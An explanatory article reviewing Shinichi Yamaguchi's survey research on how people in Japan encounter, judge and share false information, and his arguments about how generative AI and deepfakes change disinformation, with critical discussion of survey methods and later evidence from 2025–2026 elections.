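# Shinichi Yamaguchi's research on generative AI, deepfakes and false information in Japan

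## Who is Shinichi Yamaguchi, and what did the early surveys find?

Shinichi Yamaguchi (born 1986) is a Japanese economist who studies how people encounter and judge false information, and why they pass it on. Yamaguchi works at the Center for Global Communications (GLOCOM), a research institute of the International University of Japan, and specialises in econometrics, the use of statistics to estimate relationships in economic and social data. Since 2023 Yamaguchi has told government panels and newspapers that generative AI will multiply falsehoods, but most of the early survey evidence concerns the older question of whether people in Japan recognise false claims about vaccines or politicians.

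Yamaguchi first studied online pile-ons, in which crowds of users attack a person or a company. In *わが国における誹謗中傷・フェイクニュースの実態と社会的対処*, Yamaguchi (2021) told a panel of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the Communications Ministry below) that only about 0.5% of the 19,992 people in a 2014 survey had joined a pile-on in the previous year. Yamaguchi returned to the idea that a small and unrepresentative group writes much of what everyone else reads in later work on falsehoods.

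### Posts and funding

Yamaguchi also advises the government. The Cabinet Office lists Yamaguchi among the eight outside members of its AI Strategy Council (*AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*) and on a later expert panel on AI strategy (*人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*). Yamaguchi addressed the council on 26 May 2023 (Yamaguchi, 2023, *議論用資料*). Yamaguchi has also sat on several Communications Ministry panels about online information, and most of the slides used for this account come from presentations there. Those slides list Yamaguchi as an associate professor, but by April 2026 Dentsu Soken (2026), a research company that ran a survey under Yamaguchi's supervision, was using the title professor.

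Yamaguchi (2024), in *偽・誤情報問題の現状と有効な対策*, credited funding from Google Japan and from public sources, namely the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science and two programmes of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. GLOCOM and Google Japan jointly run Innovation Nippon, the project that produced the main surveys of false information. The opening slide of Yamaguchi (2023), *Withフェイク2.0時代における偽・誤情報問題の未来と求められる対策*, lists advisory roles at the marketplace app Mercari, the games company Gree, the civic-technology firm Polimill and Siemple, whose research institute counts pile-ons and dubious claims online. The 2021 slides used Siemple's figure of 2,615 dubious claims a year to show how common falsehoods were in Japan.

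The disclosures matter because Google owns YouTube and a search engine, so it has a stake in what researchers recommend about false information on platforms. A funder can influence research through the choice of questions, even if it doesn't alter the results. The early results describe the age, literacy and judgement of people who receive falsehoods, but none of them estimates how far a platform's ranking system put the falsehoods in front of those people. That may only be because the platforms hold the ranking data, which a questionnaire can't capture. In the November 2023 slides, Yamaguchi does ask platforms to share data with researchers and to keep advertising money away from sites that carry falsehoods. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that the results were distorted, but they are a reason to notice which questions the surveys leave out.

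### What the surveys count

Japan's Communications Ministry, as quoted in Dentsu-ho, distinguishes disinformation, which someone creates to do harm, from misinformation, which spreads through misunderstanding. Yamaguchi's surveys group both under one term, 偽・誤情報, or false information. This makes sense for research on the people who receive it, since they rarely know why it was written.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The word "deepfake" once referred to using machine learning to swap parts of two photographs or videos. Yamaguchi (2023), in *偽・誤情報の現状とこれから求められる対策*, uses it in the looser current sense of any fake image or video made with AI, and the word now also covers fake audio. A fact-check is a published examination of whether a specific claim is true. Media literacy is the ability to interpret media and their messages, which the surveys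 score on a scale. Yamaguchi separately measures information literacy, a skill close to reading comprehension. It is the ability to recognize when a writer's opinion has entered a text and to tell what the text does and doesn't establish.

The researchers collect false claims that circulated in Japan and that fact-checkers had already examined. They ask respondents whether they had encountered each one before, whether they think it is true, and whether they passed it on. Tanihara and Yamaguchi (2023) adapted this method to study corrections by asking participants to judge real-world false claims before and after a fact-check.

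Yamaguchi documented the sampling most fully for a September 2020 survey of people aged 15 to 69. It used 20 claims, ten about COVID-19 and ten about domestic politics, all fact-checked between January and July of that year. One was that anybody who could hold a deep breath for ten seconds was free of the virus, and another was that Shinzo Abe was the first prime minister to visit the island of Iwo Jima. The team screened a sample matched to the population by sex and age, then selected from it 4,991 people who had come across at least one claim and 1,000 who had come across none. This provided plenty of exposed people to analyse but would have made falsehoods look much more common than they are, so the researchers weighted the answers back to the exposure rate from the screening.

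After weighting, 51.7% of people had come across at least one of the 20 claims. This figure depends on the length of the list, since people are more likely to recognise at least one claim from a list of 20 than from a list of 12. It also depends on people's memory and on which claims fact-checkers had chosen. Fact-checkers tend to choose widely shared falsehoods, whereas a random sample of false claims on the Japanese internet would presumably include many that hardly anyone had seen.

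### Exposure and recognition before AI fakes were common

The baseline comes from two Innovation Nippon reports, published in 2022 and 2023. Yamaguchi wrote both with Tsukasa Tanihara, and Hidetaka Oshima co-wrote the second. In November 2023 Yamaguchi combined them into results for 18 claims, six in each of three fields. The recognition rate is the share of people who judged a claim false, among those who had encountered it.

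| Field | Had met at least one of six claims | Average recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| Politics | 26.4% | 13% |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.1% | 41.7% |

The political figure is striking, but it is also the least settled. In March of the same year Yamaguchi had given it as 20.3%, based only on the 2022 report, which covered 12 claims about vaccines and politics. The vaccine rate is identical in both presentations, so only the political figure changed. A different set of political claims or a different way of averaging could explain the change, but Yamaguchi gave no reason. In the 2020 survey, 18.8% of those who encountered false political claims recognised them as false. It seems safest to say that the rate was between one in eight and one in five, and that it was far below the rate for health claims each time.

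With a recognition rate of 13%, some of the other 87% may have been undecided rather than fooled. When Yamaguchi later reported belief and recognition side by side, a large group fell into neither category.

Yamaguchi attributes the gap between vaccines and politics to the mass media, which energetically put out correct information about vaccines. In the 2021 slides, Yamaguchi makes a similar case for COVID-19 claims, where recognition was 58.9%, and concludes that fact-checks work. But a comparison across subjects can't separate the effect of corrections from the difficulty of judging the claims. Yamaguchi also mentioned that many of the COVID-19 claims had looked doubtful from the start. A little general knowledge is enough to doubt that drinking water at 26 or 27 degrees prevents infection, while rejecting an invented quotation from a politician requires knowing what the politician said.

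The findings on age are also inconsistent. In the 2022 report, people in their fifties and sixties were worse than young people at noticing falsehoods, especially political ones, and Yamaguchi concluded that the problem is not confined to the young. In 2020, however, the ability to recognize political falsehoods did not differ by age.

These surveys classify claims by subject, not by how they were made, and they do not estimate the added effect of AI. They show how people handled falsehoods when making one still took a person some effort, which provides a baseline for later surveys.

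### Who passes falsehoods on

In the 2020 survey, 26.7% of those who encountered a falsehood passed it on without realising it was false. The most common route was telling family, friends or acquaintances in person, at 10.3%, followed by messaging apps and then Twitter, at 4.3%. Yamaguchi defined a superspreader as someone who had unwittingly passed falsehoods to more than 100 acquaintances, or to more than 10,000 people on social media. Under 1% of people were superspreaders, but they accounted for about 95% of the spread. Counting every social media follower as a person reached inflates the share of large accounts, though the spread would probably still be concentrated under a better measure.

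What sort of person shares? Yamaguchi and Tanihara (2023), in *Relationship between misinformation spreading behaviour and true/false judgments and literacy*, tested two hypotheses on vaccine and political falsehoods: that people who believe a falsehood are likelier to spread it, and that people with lower media and information literacy are likelier to spread it. They used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two values, here shared or not shared. In the form that Yamaguchi showed the ministry, the model reads roughly as follows:

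log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β₁ Determine + β₂ Literacy + β₃ Media + β₄ People + β₅ Characteristics + γ Fake

P is the probability that a given person shared a given falsehood, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of sharing. "Determine" is the person's judgment of whether the claim is true, and "Literacy" holds the literacy scores. Yamaguchi had used three of the other labels in a related model in 2021, where "Media" meant the channels through which a person gets news, "Characteristics" meant traits such as sex, age and education, and "Fake" identified the falsehood. Some claims are more tempting to share than others, so the model adjusts for each one separately and compares believers and doubters of the same claim. Each β then estimates how the odds of sharing change with one factor while the others stay fixed.

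Both hypotheses held for sharing on social media and in direct conversation. For vaccine falsehoods, people who believed the claim were 20.7 percentage points more likely to share it than people who knew it was false. The gap between people with the highest and lowest media literacy was 27.1 points. Political falsehoods showed the same tendency.

A logistic model works in odds, so the same coefficient produces different percentage-point gaps at different starting probabilities. For example, a hypothetical coefficient of 1 would raise a 10% chance of sharing to about 23%, and a 50% chance to about 73%. The 20.7-point difference is large, but without the sharing rate among doubters, we cannot tell whether believers share twice as often or five times as often. The literacy figure compares the two ends of the scale, but most people fall somewhere between them, so two ordinary respondents would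 differ by less.

The data also don't establish what causes what. They come from a survey in which people reported their own beliefs and sharing. Belief may well lead to sharing, but somebody who has already told friends that a vaccine is dangerous has a reason to go on believing it, and a trait outside the model, such as distrust of doctors, could drive both. Similarly, the data show that less literate people share more, but not whether teaching them would make them share less.

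Yamaguchi and Tanihara advise people to assume, when they take in information, that those who believe a falsehood tend to spread it more. This is sensible advice, but the earlier survey complicates it. The regression covers only whether a person shares, so someone who tells one cousin counts the same as someone who shares with 10,000 followers. If fewer than one person in a hundred accounts for most of the reach, their beliefs affect what the public sees far more than the average gap between believers and doubters does. Encouragingly, Yamaguchi found that these superspreaders tended to change their minds when they saw corrections on social media.

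### Two falsehoods and support for politicians

In a fiscal 2019 study, Yamaguchi examined whether falsehoods change political opinion, using two real examples. One was that Abe had told parliament that raising taxes on the wealthy was a ridiculous policy. The other was that Renho, an opposition lawmaker, had opposed the 2004 revision of the child abuse prevention law. Yamaguchi measured how many people lowered their support for the politician concerned, grouping them by how strongly they had supported that politician before.

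Weak supporters, such as those who "somewhat" supported Abe, were the most likely to lower their support, and the same pattern appeared for Renho. Because the two politicians came from opposing camps, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one party's voters. Yamaguchi concluded in 2023 that falsehoods can affect election results because weak supporters are numerous. A small drop in support may also be enough for a weak supporter to stop being one, while a devoted supporter would probably still vote the same way.

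Yamaguchi calls the study an experiment, but the analysis covers only people who believed the falsehood, 4,297 for the claim about Abe and 4,615 for the claim about Renho. Some of them had first heard it from the questionnaire. The results therefore describe what happens after people believe a falsehood, and don't show how often falsehoods reach and convince people. His slides also describe no comparison group that saw a harmless statement or a true criticism, which would show how much of the drop in ratings came from the falsehood and how much from being asked to reconsider a politician. People who lowered their rating on the questionnaire also might not change their vote weeks later.

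A hypothetical example shows how much the missing steps matter. Suppose a falsehood reaches one voter in ten, half of those believe it, and a fifth of the believers think less of its target. That is 1% of the electorate, and not all of them would necessarily vote differently. Yamaguchi argued in 2024 that changing the minds of 5 to 10% of people is enough to produce an entirely different political situation. In this example, a single falsehood would fall well short of that range, though it could still decide a close race, and a campaign using dozens of falsehoods might reach it. To find out, researchers would need to know how many voters a falsehood reached and how those voters then voted, compared with similar people who never saw it.

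## How does generative AI change disinformation, in Yamaguchi's account?

Yamaguchi's argument about generative AI is largely about how easily people can make falsehoods, which matters if it takes dozens of them to shift an election. In May 2023 Yamaguchi warned the AI Strategy Council that the "democratisation" of deepfakes and influence operations could bring an explosive increase in false information. By November Yamaguchi was calling the change "popularisation", meaning that anyone, not only a specialist, can now make a deepfake. Yamaguchi calls the resulting period "With Fake 2.0", in which people must live with a far larger volume of AI-made falsehoods.

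### The motives stay the same and the cost falls

Yamaguchi traces disinformation to two main motives, money and politics, both of which drove it before generative AI. Students in Macedonia were mass-producing fake news articles well before chatbots could write them. In the three months before the 2016 US presidential election, people shared falsehoods favouring Donald Trump 30 million times and falsehoods favouring Hillary Clinton 7.6 million times.

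The money motive depends on the attention economy. There is far more information online than anyone can read, so attention is scarce, and whoever captures it can sell it to advertisers. An accurate article earns no more per view than an invented one, and it usually costs more to produce. Content that provokes a fast, intuitive reaction attracts the most attention. The answers in 国際大学GLOCOM's *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024), a survey of 5,000 people, are consistent with this. Among those who had passed on a falsehood without realising it, 30.0% had found it interesting, and 23.3% wanted to express the anger or anxiety it had caused them.

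Yamaguchi expects more or less the same motives to drive disinformation in the AI period, but on a larger scale, because anyone can now produce it. In economic terms, a person makes a falsehood when the expected gain (advertising income, votes, a laugh) outweighs the money, time and skill required. When less is required, people with only a little to gain start making falsehoods too. The literature review in the 2024 study describes such people, some of whom had faked images or videos without much malice, because it seemed funny or because they wanted to be talked about.

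The number of falsehoods could grow much faster than the damage they do, though Yamaguchi doesn't make this point. The newcomers are making falsehoods that weren't worth making before, often because hardly anyone would have looked at them. But cheaper tools also help established operators, whose falsehoods already reach an audience.

Criminals now also use AI to make money in a way that the 2023 argument doesn't cover. Daisuke Furuta (2026), in *AIの「答え」が詐欺の入口になるとき*, described how they push lookalike shopping sites up the search rankings so that chatbots recommend them. Furuta, a journalist and former editor of the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC), cited the security company Trend Micro, which counted at least 6,969 visits between January and August 2026 from generative AI services to sites it had flagged as fraudulent. Yamaguchi had treated AI mainly as a tool for making false content, but in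 these frauds it leads victims to false content that the criminals may have made without AI.

### Opinion manipulation as a cheap service

Yamaguchi says opinion manipulation is also becoming available to more people. The main example is an organisation that created some 40,000 invented online personas, used AI to write their social media posts, and sold this as a service. It had already worked on elections in several countries and reportedly offered posts in Japanese. In May 2023 Yamaguchi also pointed to influence campaigns that were using a cheap subscription service to make deepfakes. In November 2024 Yamaguchi cited a finding by the US organisation Freedom House that people in at least 16 countries had used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues between June 2022 and May 2023.

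A client of such a service needs money but no skill. People judge how common an opinion is partly by how many accounts express it, so rented accounts can make a fringe opinion look common without convincing anyone of a particular claim. This works even if every post is a matter of taste that no fact-checker could call false. A buyer can now deliberately create the lopsidedness that Yamaguchi found in pile-ons.

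It is less clear how much of this depends on generative AI. In *｢世論誘導なんて簡単にできちゃう｣*, Masakazu Honda (2026) reported on "phone farms", which use masses of fake accounts to sell artificial reach. A test post from an unknown account collected a million views in six minutes. Buying views doesn't require a language model, but AI presumably makes the fake accounts harder to notice by letting thousands of them post different sentences instead of the same one.

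### News organisations as disguise and as victim

Yamaguchi argues that AI also weakens the trusted sources people need when false information fills the internet. Someone can present a falsehood as news, or a newsroom can mistake a fake image for a real one and broadcast it. Newsrooms can also introduce errors by using AI themselves, as when one publication's AI-written health article contained 18 inaccuracies. Yamaguchi also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which had identified 49 sites that AI appeared to have written almost entirely.

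The fake Pentagon explosion of May 2023 combines the first two problems. An image that seemed to show an explosion near the US Department of Defense spread online, and an account falsely using Bloomberg's name, "Bloomberg Feed", also posted it. A major Indian television channel reported the explosion as real. Share prices fell briefly before recovering. This is the best documented of Yamaguchi's cases because the harm is visible in market prices, which are recorded by the second. Fewer traders might have reacted without the Bloomberg name. A skilled person with photo-editing software could have made a similar picture years earlier, but by 2023 people without that skill could make one too.

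Yamaguchi offers less evidence about the Japanese cases. During floods in Shizuoka prefecture in September 2022, fake images of the flooding spread on social media. Yamaguchi uses them as an example of falsehoods that cause confusion in an emergency. In November 2023, a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spread. It was made to look like part of a news programme, which gave it the apparent authority of a broadcaster as well as the prime minister. Yamaguchi gives no audience figure for either case and describes no resulting harm. The cases show that people in Japan were making such fakes and that others were sharing them, which is enough to support the claim about cost but not the claim about damage.

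Yamaguchi reports that a fake video of a fashion model declaring support for Israel received more than 30 million views. That figure doesn't measure how many people believed the video, and some must have watched it because they had heard it was fake.

### What happens to real pictures

Yamaguchi also argues that once convincing fakes are common, people have to consider that any photograph, even a genuine one, might come from an AI. A little checking used to settle many cases, but Yamaguchi expects that to work less and less often. In November 2023, Yamaguchi predicted that within a year or two people would be unable to verify text, images or video by eye.

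Detection software also makes mistakes. Yamaguchi showed a case in which a tool had reportedly labeled a real image as AI-made. Such errors do more damage than a detector's accuracy suggests. If 1% of 100,000 pictures were fake, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both fakes and real pictures would catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 real pictures. About five out of six flagged pictures would be real. These numbers are invented, but with any imperfect detector, the share of flagged pictures that are real grows as fakes become rarer. Detectors may therefore spread the most doubt while AI fakes are still uncommon.

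In an experiment in the 2024 study, researchers showed people five headlines and asked them to pick the one that interested them most. Those told beforehand that the headlines might include false information took about 18 seconds longer to choose than the others. 国際大学GLOCOM presents this delay as a burden that false information imposes merely by existing.

This is decent evidence that suspicion slows people down, since participants took longer even though they were asked only what interested them, not what was true. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the warning concerned false information in general. The delay also doesn't show that anyone rejected a true headline, which is the outcome Yamaguchi fears. A warning given just before a task is stronger than a vague awareness that deepfakes exist, and its effect probably fades long before people finish reading the day's headlines. Some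 of the extra time may be well spent. In the same survey, teenagers reported spending 13.3 minutes a day checking whether information was correct, more than any other age group, and media literacy teachers would presumably want them to spend more.

This result is awkward for anyone who warns the public about deepfakes, including Yamaguchi, because in the experiment the warning caused the delay. The study's literature review raises a similar concern, that fear of AI-made falsehoods could reduce trust in the news. If AI fakes are rare, frequent warnings about them could do more harm than the fakes do.

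### How many AI fakes have appeared?

In November 2024, however, Yamaguchi said that fake images and videos made with AI were still a limited part of all false information, though they could increase explosively as the technology improved. Yamaguchi also remarked that people who spread falsehoods will use any means that achieves their purpose, which explains why the AI share was small. Someone who wants to mislead voters can relabel an old photograph in a minute, and has no reason to generate a new one until doing so is just as easy.

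The prediction is hard to refute because it gives no date or quantity, but it can now be compared with some events. One is the 2025 race for the leadership of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's governing party, which Sanae Takaichi won. San-in Chuo Shimpo (2026), in *自民党総裁選動画問題*, reported that the head of an IT company later testified to having used their own generative AI software to mass-produce videos aimed at rival candidates, and to having posted them on social media. This is very close to what Yamaguchi described in 2023: one operator, a political purpose, and a volume that would once have taken a team. It doesn't show that the videos affected the outcome. Only LDP lawmakers and party members vote in a leadership race, so most people who came across the videos couldn't vote in it.

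GMO Brand Security, which protects companies against impersonation, and NABLAS, an AI company that develops detection technology, collected social media posts about the general election of February 2026. They searched X, TikTok and Facebook for 1,391 election-related terms and gathered 3,518,661 posts, including reposts, from 27 January to 7 February. GMOブランドセキュリティ's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) reports no noticeable increase in AI fake videos and images during the campaign, but the proportion of AI-generated images and videos grew to as much as 1.46 times its level on the day the campaign officially opened. On X and Facebook, posts containing AI-generated material also tended to spread more easily.

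The two findings are compatible because AI-generated content isn't necessarily false. A supporter who asks an image generator for a heroic portrait of a candidate adds to the AI share without deceiving anyone. The figure of 1.46 is a maximum, because the analysts chose the pair of dates between which the share rose most. That method can make an ordinary fluctuation look like a trend.

The bigger weakness is how the analysts identified AI material. They relied mainly on visible watermarks, such as the logo that some generators stamp on a video, because platforms strip out most of the hidden data that would reveal a file's origin. Someone who intends to deceive will crop the logo or use a generator that doesn't add one. "No noticeable increase" could therefore mean that there were few deceptive fakes, or only that few had visible watermarks. GMOブランドセキュリティ acknowledges that third parties can't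 accurately identify AI fakes with current technology, which is roughly what Yamaguchi had predicted for the human eye. Both companies would have a commercial interest in finding many fakes but didn't report many, which counts in favour of the result.

In *災害や事件の際のディープフェイク？*, the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC, 2026) summarised a week of its checks from early September 2026, though one week is a tiny sample. An AI video of a bear eating bread that someone had dumped in a national park had passed 20,000 views. A post claiming fraud in the Kagawa governor's election, because broadcasters had named the winner before officials counted the votes, had passed 220,000. The claim needed no AI and came from a misunderstanding of how broadcasters use voter surveys. A video of an elephant rescuing someone from a flood in Nepal was online before the flood happened. JFC also found an AI-made campaign poster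 for a candidate in the Okinawa governor's election, and it now expects fake posters or speech pictures in almost any prominent race.

Some commenters took the bear video seriously even though it carried a visible label identifying it as AI-made, so it can't have persuaded them by being undetectable. One of them suspected foreigners of trying to discredit Japanese people.

The role of AI varies across Yamaguchi's recent writing. Yamaguchi (2026) explains that the 2024 elections prompted the book *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms*, because excitement on social media had begun to show up in votes. Yamaguchi blames clipped videos and fragments of information that spread quickly and displace context. Clipping a real speech is a much older technique than deepfakes. Another book, *嘘で満ちていく社会* (Yamaguchi, 2026), followed in June 2026 and covers how falsehoods and conspiracy theories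 spread and how ordinary people unknowingly help. A magazine article by Yamaguchi the next month again gives AI a prominent role, in combination with bots (automated accounts) and foreign interference. The article treats foreign interference as a realistic danger since the upper house election of 2025. Its headline refers to "traces" of foreign involvement, which can establish that somebody tried to interfere, but it is harder to establish whether any voters responded.

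### Is supply what limits false information?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their central point is that producing more misinformation changes little unless people also want more of it. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, yet most people see few of them, while a small group that wants them finds plenty. They argued that better fakes also make little difference, since anyone who wanted a convincing one could already edit a photograph or put a false caption on a real one.

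Much of Yamaguchi's own evidence supports this. The 15 falsehoods in the 2024 survey included the claims that saunas kill 17,000 people a year and that Japan had been cut off from diplomatic relations with the world under an earlier government. Each claim takes one sentence to write, so AI can hardly make it easier to produce. Of the people who passed a falsehood on, 48.1% did so in conversation with family, friends or acquaintances, where picture quality presumably matters less than who is talking.

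Yamaguchi's view that attention is scarce is a problem for the argument about volume. If he is right, a tenfold increase in falsehoods can't produce a tenfold increase in reading, because the new falsehoods compete for the same hours with the old ones and with other content, such as football and cooking videos. They do more harm only if they are better at winning attention. The finding that AI-generated posts spread more readily on X and Facebook hints that they may be, but the posts could also spread more because they are novel or because campaigners put their effort into images.

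Evidence from abroad is similar. Furuta concluded in November 2026 that a flood of AI content had not visibly decided the US midterm elections. A shift of half a percentage point could still decide a close seat without anyone being able to trace it to a video. But the midterms took place three years after Yamaguchi's warning, with far better tools available, and an overwhelming effect should have been hard to miss.

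The objection is strongest against the inference from more falsehoods to more harm, on which "With Fake 2.0" depends. It is much weaker against the claim that cost and skill requirements have fallen, which the LDP videos illustrate well. It also doesn't refute the concern about manipulation for hire, because a client who buys 40,000 personas is buying apparent popularity, which doesn't require the public to have an appetite for falsehoods.

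Emergencies are another exception. In the first hour after an earthquake or an explosion, people want pictures and there are few real ones, so supply is the constraint for a while. The fake Pentagon image did its damage during such a shortage. Within minutes, before photographers arrive, a generator can produce a picture that matches the event better than an old photograph would.

Fraud doesn't need a mass audience. Yamaguchi notes that criminals frequently use fake voices to cheat people and companies, and a cloned voice only has to convince the one employee who can approve a payment. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake only needs the public to know that deepfakes exist, even if few are in circulation.

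## How many people in Japan recognise false content?

The newest evidence on whether people in Japan recognise false content comes from *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026), an online survey that the Communications Ministry (総務省) ran from 8 to 13 May 2026 with advice from Yamaguchi and Fujio Toriumi, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. The ministry questioned 5,640 people aged 15 and over and weighted the answers to the 2020 census. About a third had come across at least one of seven false claims. They rated the claims they had come across as true or probably true 48.4% of the time and as false or probably false 21.1% of the time (the recognition rate). They chose neither in the other 30.5% of cases.

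JFC had already found all seven claims false, including that immigrants make up 98% of prisoners in Sweden and that Japan had passed an "anti-Islam law" banning mosques and burqas. Of the people who had seen the Swedish claim, 53.3% passed it on, compared with 15.3% of those who had seen the claim that foreigners free-ride on Japan's health insurance and welfare. This difference may not mean that the Swedish claim itself is more likely to be shared, because people who remember a statistic about Swedish prisons may simply talk about immigration a lot.

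The ministry also showed respondents eight true statements, on subjects such as consumer prices and earthquake drills, and scored their answers to all 15. A third of respondents judged fewer than 20% correctly, whereas guessing true or false at random would give about 50%. However, "neither" presumably counts as a wrong answer, so many low scorers may have been unwilling to commit themselves rather than mistaken.

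The previous year's wave, 総務省's *ICTリテラシー実態調査について*, had 2,820 respondents and 15 false claims. Belief was almost the same, at 47.7%, but recognition was higher, at 26.7%. The ministry changed both the claims and the sample between the waves, so the difference doesn't show that people got worse at recognising false content. Among people in their thirties who had met a false claim, the share who passed one on fell from 50.9% to 28.1%, and habits rarely change that much in 13 months. The ministry also asked whether people were doing anything to improve their own literacy, which doesn't depend on the claims used. The share doing little or nothing fell from 75.3% to 65.8%.

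### A thousand encounters with a falsehood

The 2024 Innovation Nippon study is older but far more detailed. In February 2024, GLOCOM at the International University of Japan screened 20,000 people aged 15 to 69 and found that 37.0% had encountered at least one of 15 false claims that had circulated in 2022 and 2023. The claims covered five fields, with three in each: politics favouring conservatives, politics favouring liberals, health, war, and diversity. The main survey then covered 3,700 people who had encountered at least one of the claims and 1,300 who had encountered none.

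Out of every 1,000 encounters between a person and one of these claims, the person judges the claim true in about 515, judges it false in 145 and is undecided in 340. The person passes the claim on in about 173.

"Only 14.5% notice" and "about half are taken in" therefore describe the same data. Some of the 14.5% were right partly by luck. Asked how they could tell, 27.3% of those who recognised a falsehood said that it seemed odd once they thought about it, 21.7% had noticed that the source was unclear, and 24.9% had no particular reason.

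| Survey | False claims | Judged true | Undecided | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 国際大学GLOCOM, February 2024 | 15 | 51.5% | 34.0% | 14.5% |
| 総務省, spring 2025 | 15 | 47.7% | 25.6% | 26.7% |
| 総務省, May 2026 | 7 | 48.4% | 30.5% | 21.1% |

The share of people who believed false claims stayed close to half across three different lists of claims, while the share who recognised them as false varied. 国際大学GLOCOM wrote in 2024 that recognition had barely changed since fiscal 2019. That is roughly right for political claims, but not for health claims, which people recognised far more often than political ones in the earlier surveys but not in 2024. The new health claims included one that a Philippine court had issued an international arrest warrant for Bill Gates, and one that food labels list cricket-derived ingredients only as "amino acids". Newspapers had not spent two years correcting these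 claims, which fits Yamaguchi's explanation for the earlier gap, though the claims may also have been harder to recognise as false.

### Who passes them on

The sharing figures for 2024 (17.3%) and 2026 (20.3%) do not establish an increase, because they measure different things. The 2024 figure is an average over encounters, whereas the 2026 figure is the share of people who passed on at least one claim, so someone who has met four claims has four chances to be counted.

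People most often shared false content in conversation in 2024 (48.1% of 173 shared encounters), followed by reposting and similar actions on social media (27.0%), with some overlap. The ministry's 2025 figures were 58.7% for conversation, 44.3% for email and messaging apps, and 44.4% for posts to strangers. 国際大学GLOCOM also interviewed five people who had once shared falsehoods and now checked information. They had shared them almost entirely face to face, usually when the topic affected their health or money, or was something to chat about with friends and colleagues.

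Younger people are more likely to share false claims. In 2026, 40.9% of teenagers who had encountered a false claim passed one on, compared with 10.8% of people in their fifties and 11.9% of people in their sixties. But teenagers believed the claims about as often as people in their sixties did (51.4% and 51.0% of the time). Something other than belief must explain most of the difference in sharing between these two groups, and having more people to message may be part of it.

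In the 2024 regression, people who judged a claim true were the most likely to share it, but people who judged it false were more likely to share it than people who were undecided. This suggests that sharing does not always mean endorsement. In the ministry's 2025 data, 163 of the 215 people who had shared a falsehood had done so at least once while thinking it might be wrong. In 2026, 18.4% of sharers said they had wanted to find out whether the information was true. These surveys therefore count someone who asks a sister "is this right?" as a spreader, and can't distinguish that person from someone trying to convince others.

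The 2026 survey also asked about pausing to think before sharing, a habit the ministry promotes. 79.2% of respondents said they would like to do this. But in 54.2% of the cases where someone shared a falsehood, they had paused first. What people did during the pause seems to matter more. Among those who paused and held back, 44.9% had checked where the information came from, compared with 27.7% of those who paused and shared. The gap was smaller for web searches, at 54.2% and 48.0%. Only 106 people paused and held back, so these figures are rough.

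### Literacy, and confidence in it

In a regression by GLOCOM at the International University of Japan, media literacy, information literacy and critical thinking had no statistically significant effect on whether people recognised falsehoods. People who scored higher on any of the three were less likely to share falsehoods, and media literacy had the largest effect.

For example, one of the 15 claims was that two lawmakers from the small party Reiwa Shinsengumi had not attended the upper house for a single day. General skill in reading media doesn't help a reader tell whether this is true, but a careful reader may decide not to repeat the claim.

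People who *rated themselves* highly as critical thinkers recognised fewer falsehoods and shared more of them. Yamaguchi has compared this with an American study in which most people overestimated their ability to judge news, and the overconfident were more likely to believe and share political falsehoods. Yamaguchi concluded that teaching should not tell people they are now safe from false information. The Japanese finding is a correlation, so it can't show that confidence causes the mistakes. Someone who has absorbed many false claims from videos about "what the media won't tell you" may well feel like a critical thinker as a result.

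The ministry's 2026 survey is weaker evidence of a link between low literacy and sharing falsehoods than its headlines suggest. In a five-question test on how false information works, 48.9% of people who had shared a falsehood got every question wrong, against 24.7% of those who had encountered one and not shared it. Each question asks for all the correct statements, so a person who ticks two of the three right answers presumably gets no credit. Respondents who click through without reading would fail the test, and some of them would also tick "shared" at random, which would create an apparent link even if there were no real one. This could explain a good part of the gap, but I doubt it explains all of it, since literacy was also associated with less sharing in the 2024 regression.

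The ministry found that people who judged claims accurately had higher literacy scores, which the 2024 study did not find. In the least accurate group, 53.5% failed every literacy question, compared with 19.9% in the most accurate group. The ministry simply compared groups, while the 2024 study used a regression that held factors such as interest in news fixed. The ministry's accuracy score also includes true statements, which people who follow the news are more likely to judge correctly.

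The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' English summary, *Publication of the Results of Survey on ICT Literacy* (2026), reports that 61.5% of people who said they "can spot deepfakes" failed every question. However, the survey did not show respondents any deepfakes. It asked whether the statement that they could not spot a deepfake and would be deceived applied to them, and the 61.5% figure covers the 630 people who answered "does not apply". Among those who answered "somewhat does not apply", 39.1% failed every question, almost exactly the average for all respondents.

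The sudden jump at the end of the scale seems more likely to come from people choosing the most negative answer to every question than from overconfidence. Overconfidence should also make mildly confident people do slightly worse than average. The failure rate was similarly high, at 70.0%, among people who said they did not want to avoid spreading information carelessly, which has nothing to do with confidence.

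The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) also reports that people who think they could be fooled judge claims more accurately. In the most accurate group, 64.1% thought they could be fooled, against 48.3% in the least accurate. However, the most accurate group was also more likely to think they could *not* be fooled, at 16.7% against 12.5%. The groups differed mainly in the share with no opinion, which was 19.2% in the most accurate group and 39.2% in the least accurate. Among those who had an opinion, about 79% in both groups thought they could be fooled. Accuracy therefore goes with having an opinion rather than with modesty, which is close to automatic, since a habit of answering "neither" presumably lowers the accuracy score.

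### Other countries, and other surveyors

Yamaguchi told a ministry panel in November 2024 that Japan's resistance to false information is low, citing a joint survey with the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. Japanese respondents knew fewer of the terms that describe online information than Americans and South Koreans did, and were less likely to check information even occasionally. These results measure vocabulary and reported habits, not how often people recognise false content. More frequent checking doesn't necessarily mean better recognition, since people in the 2024 study who checked claims by reading other users' comments were worse at recognising falsehoods.

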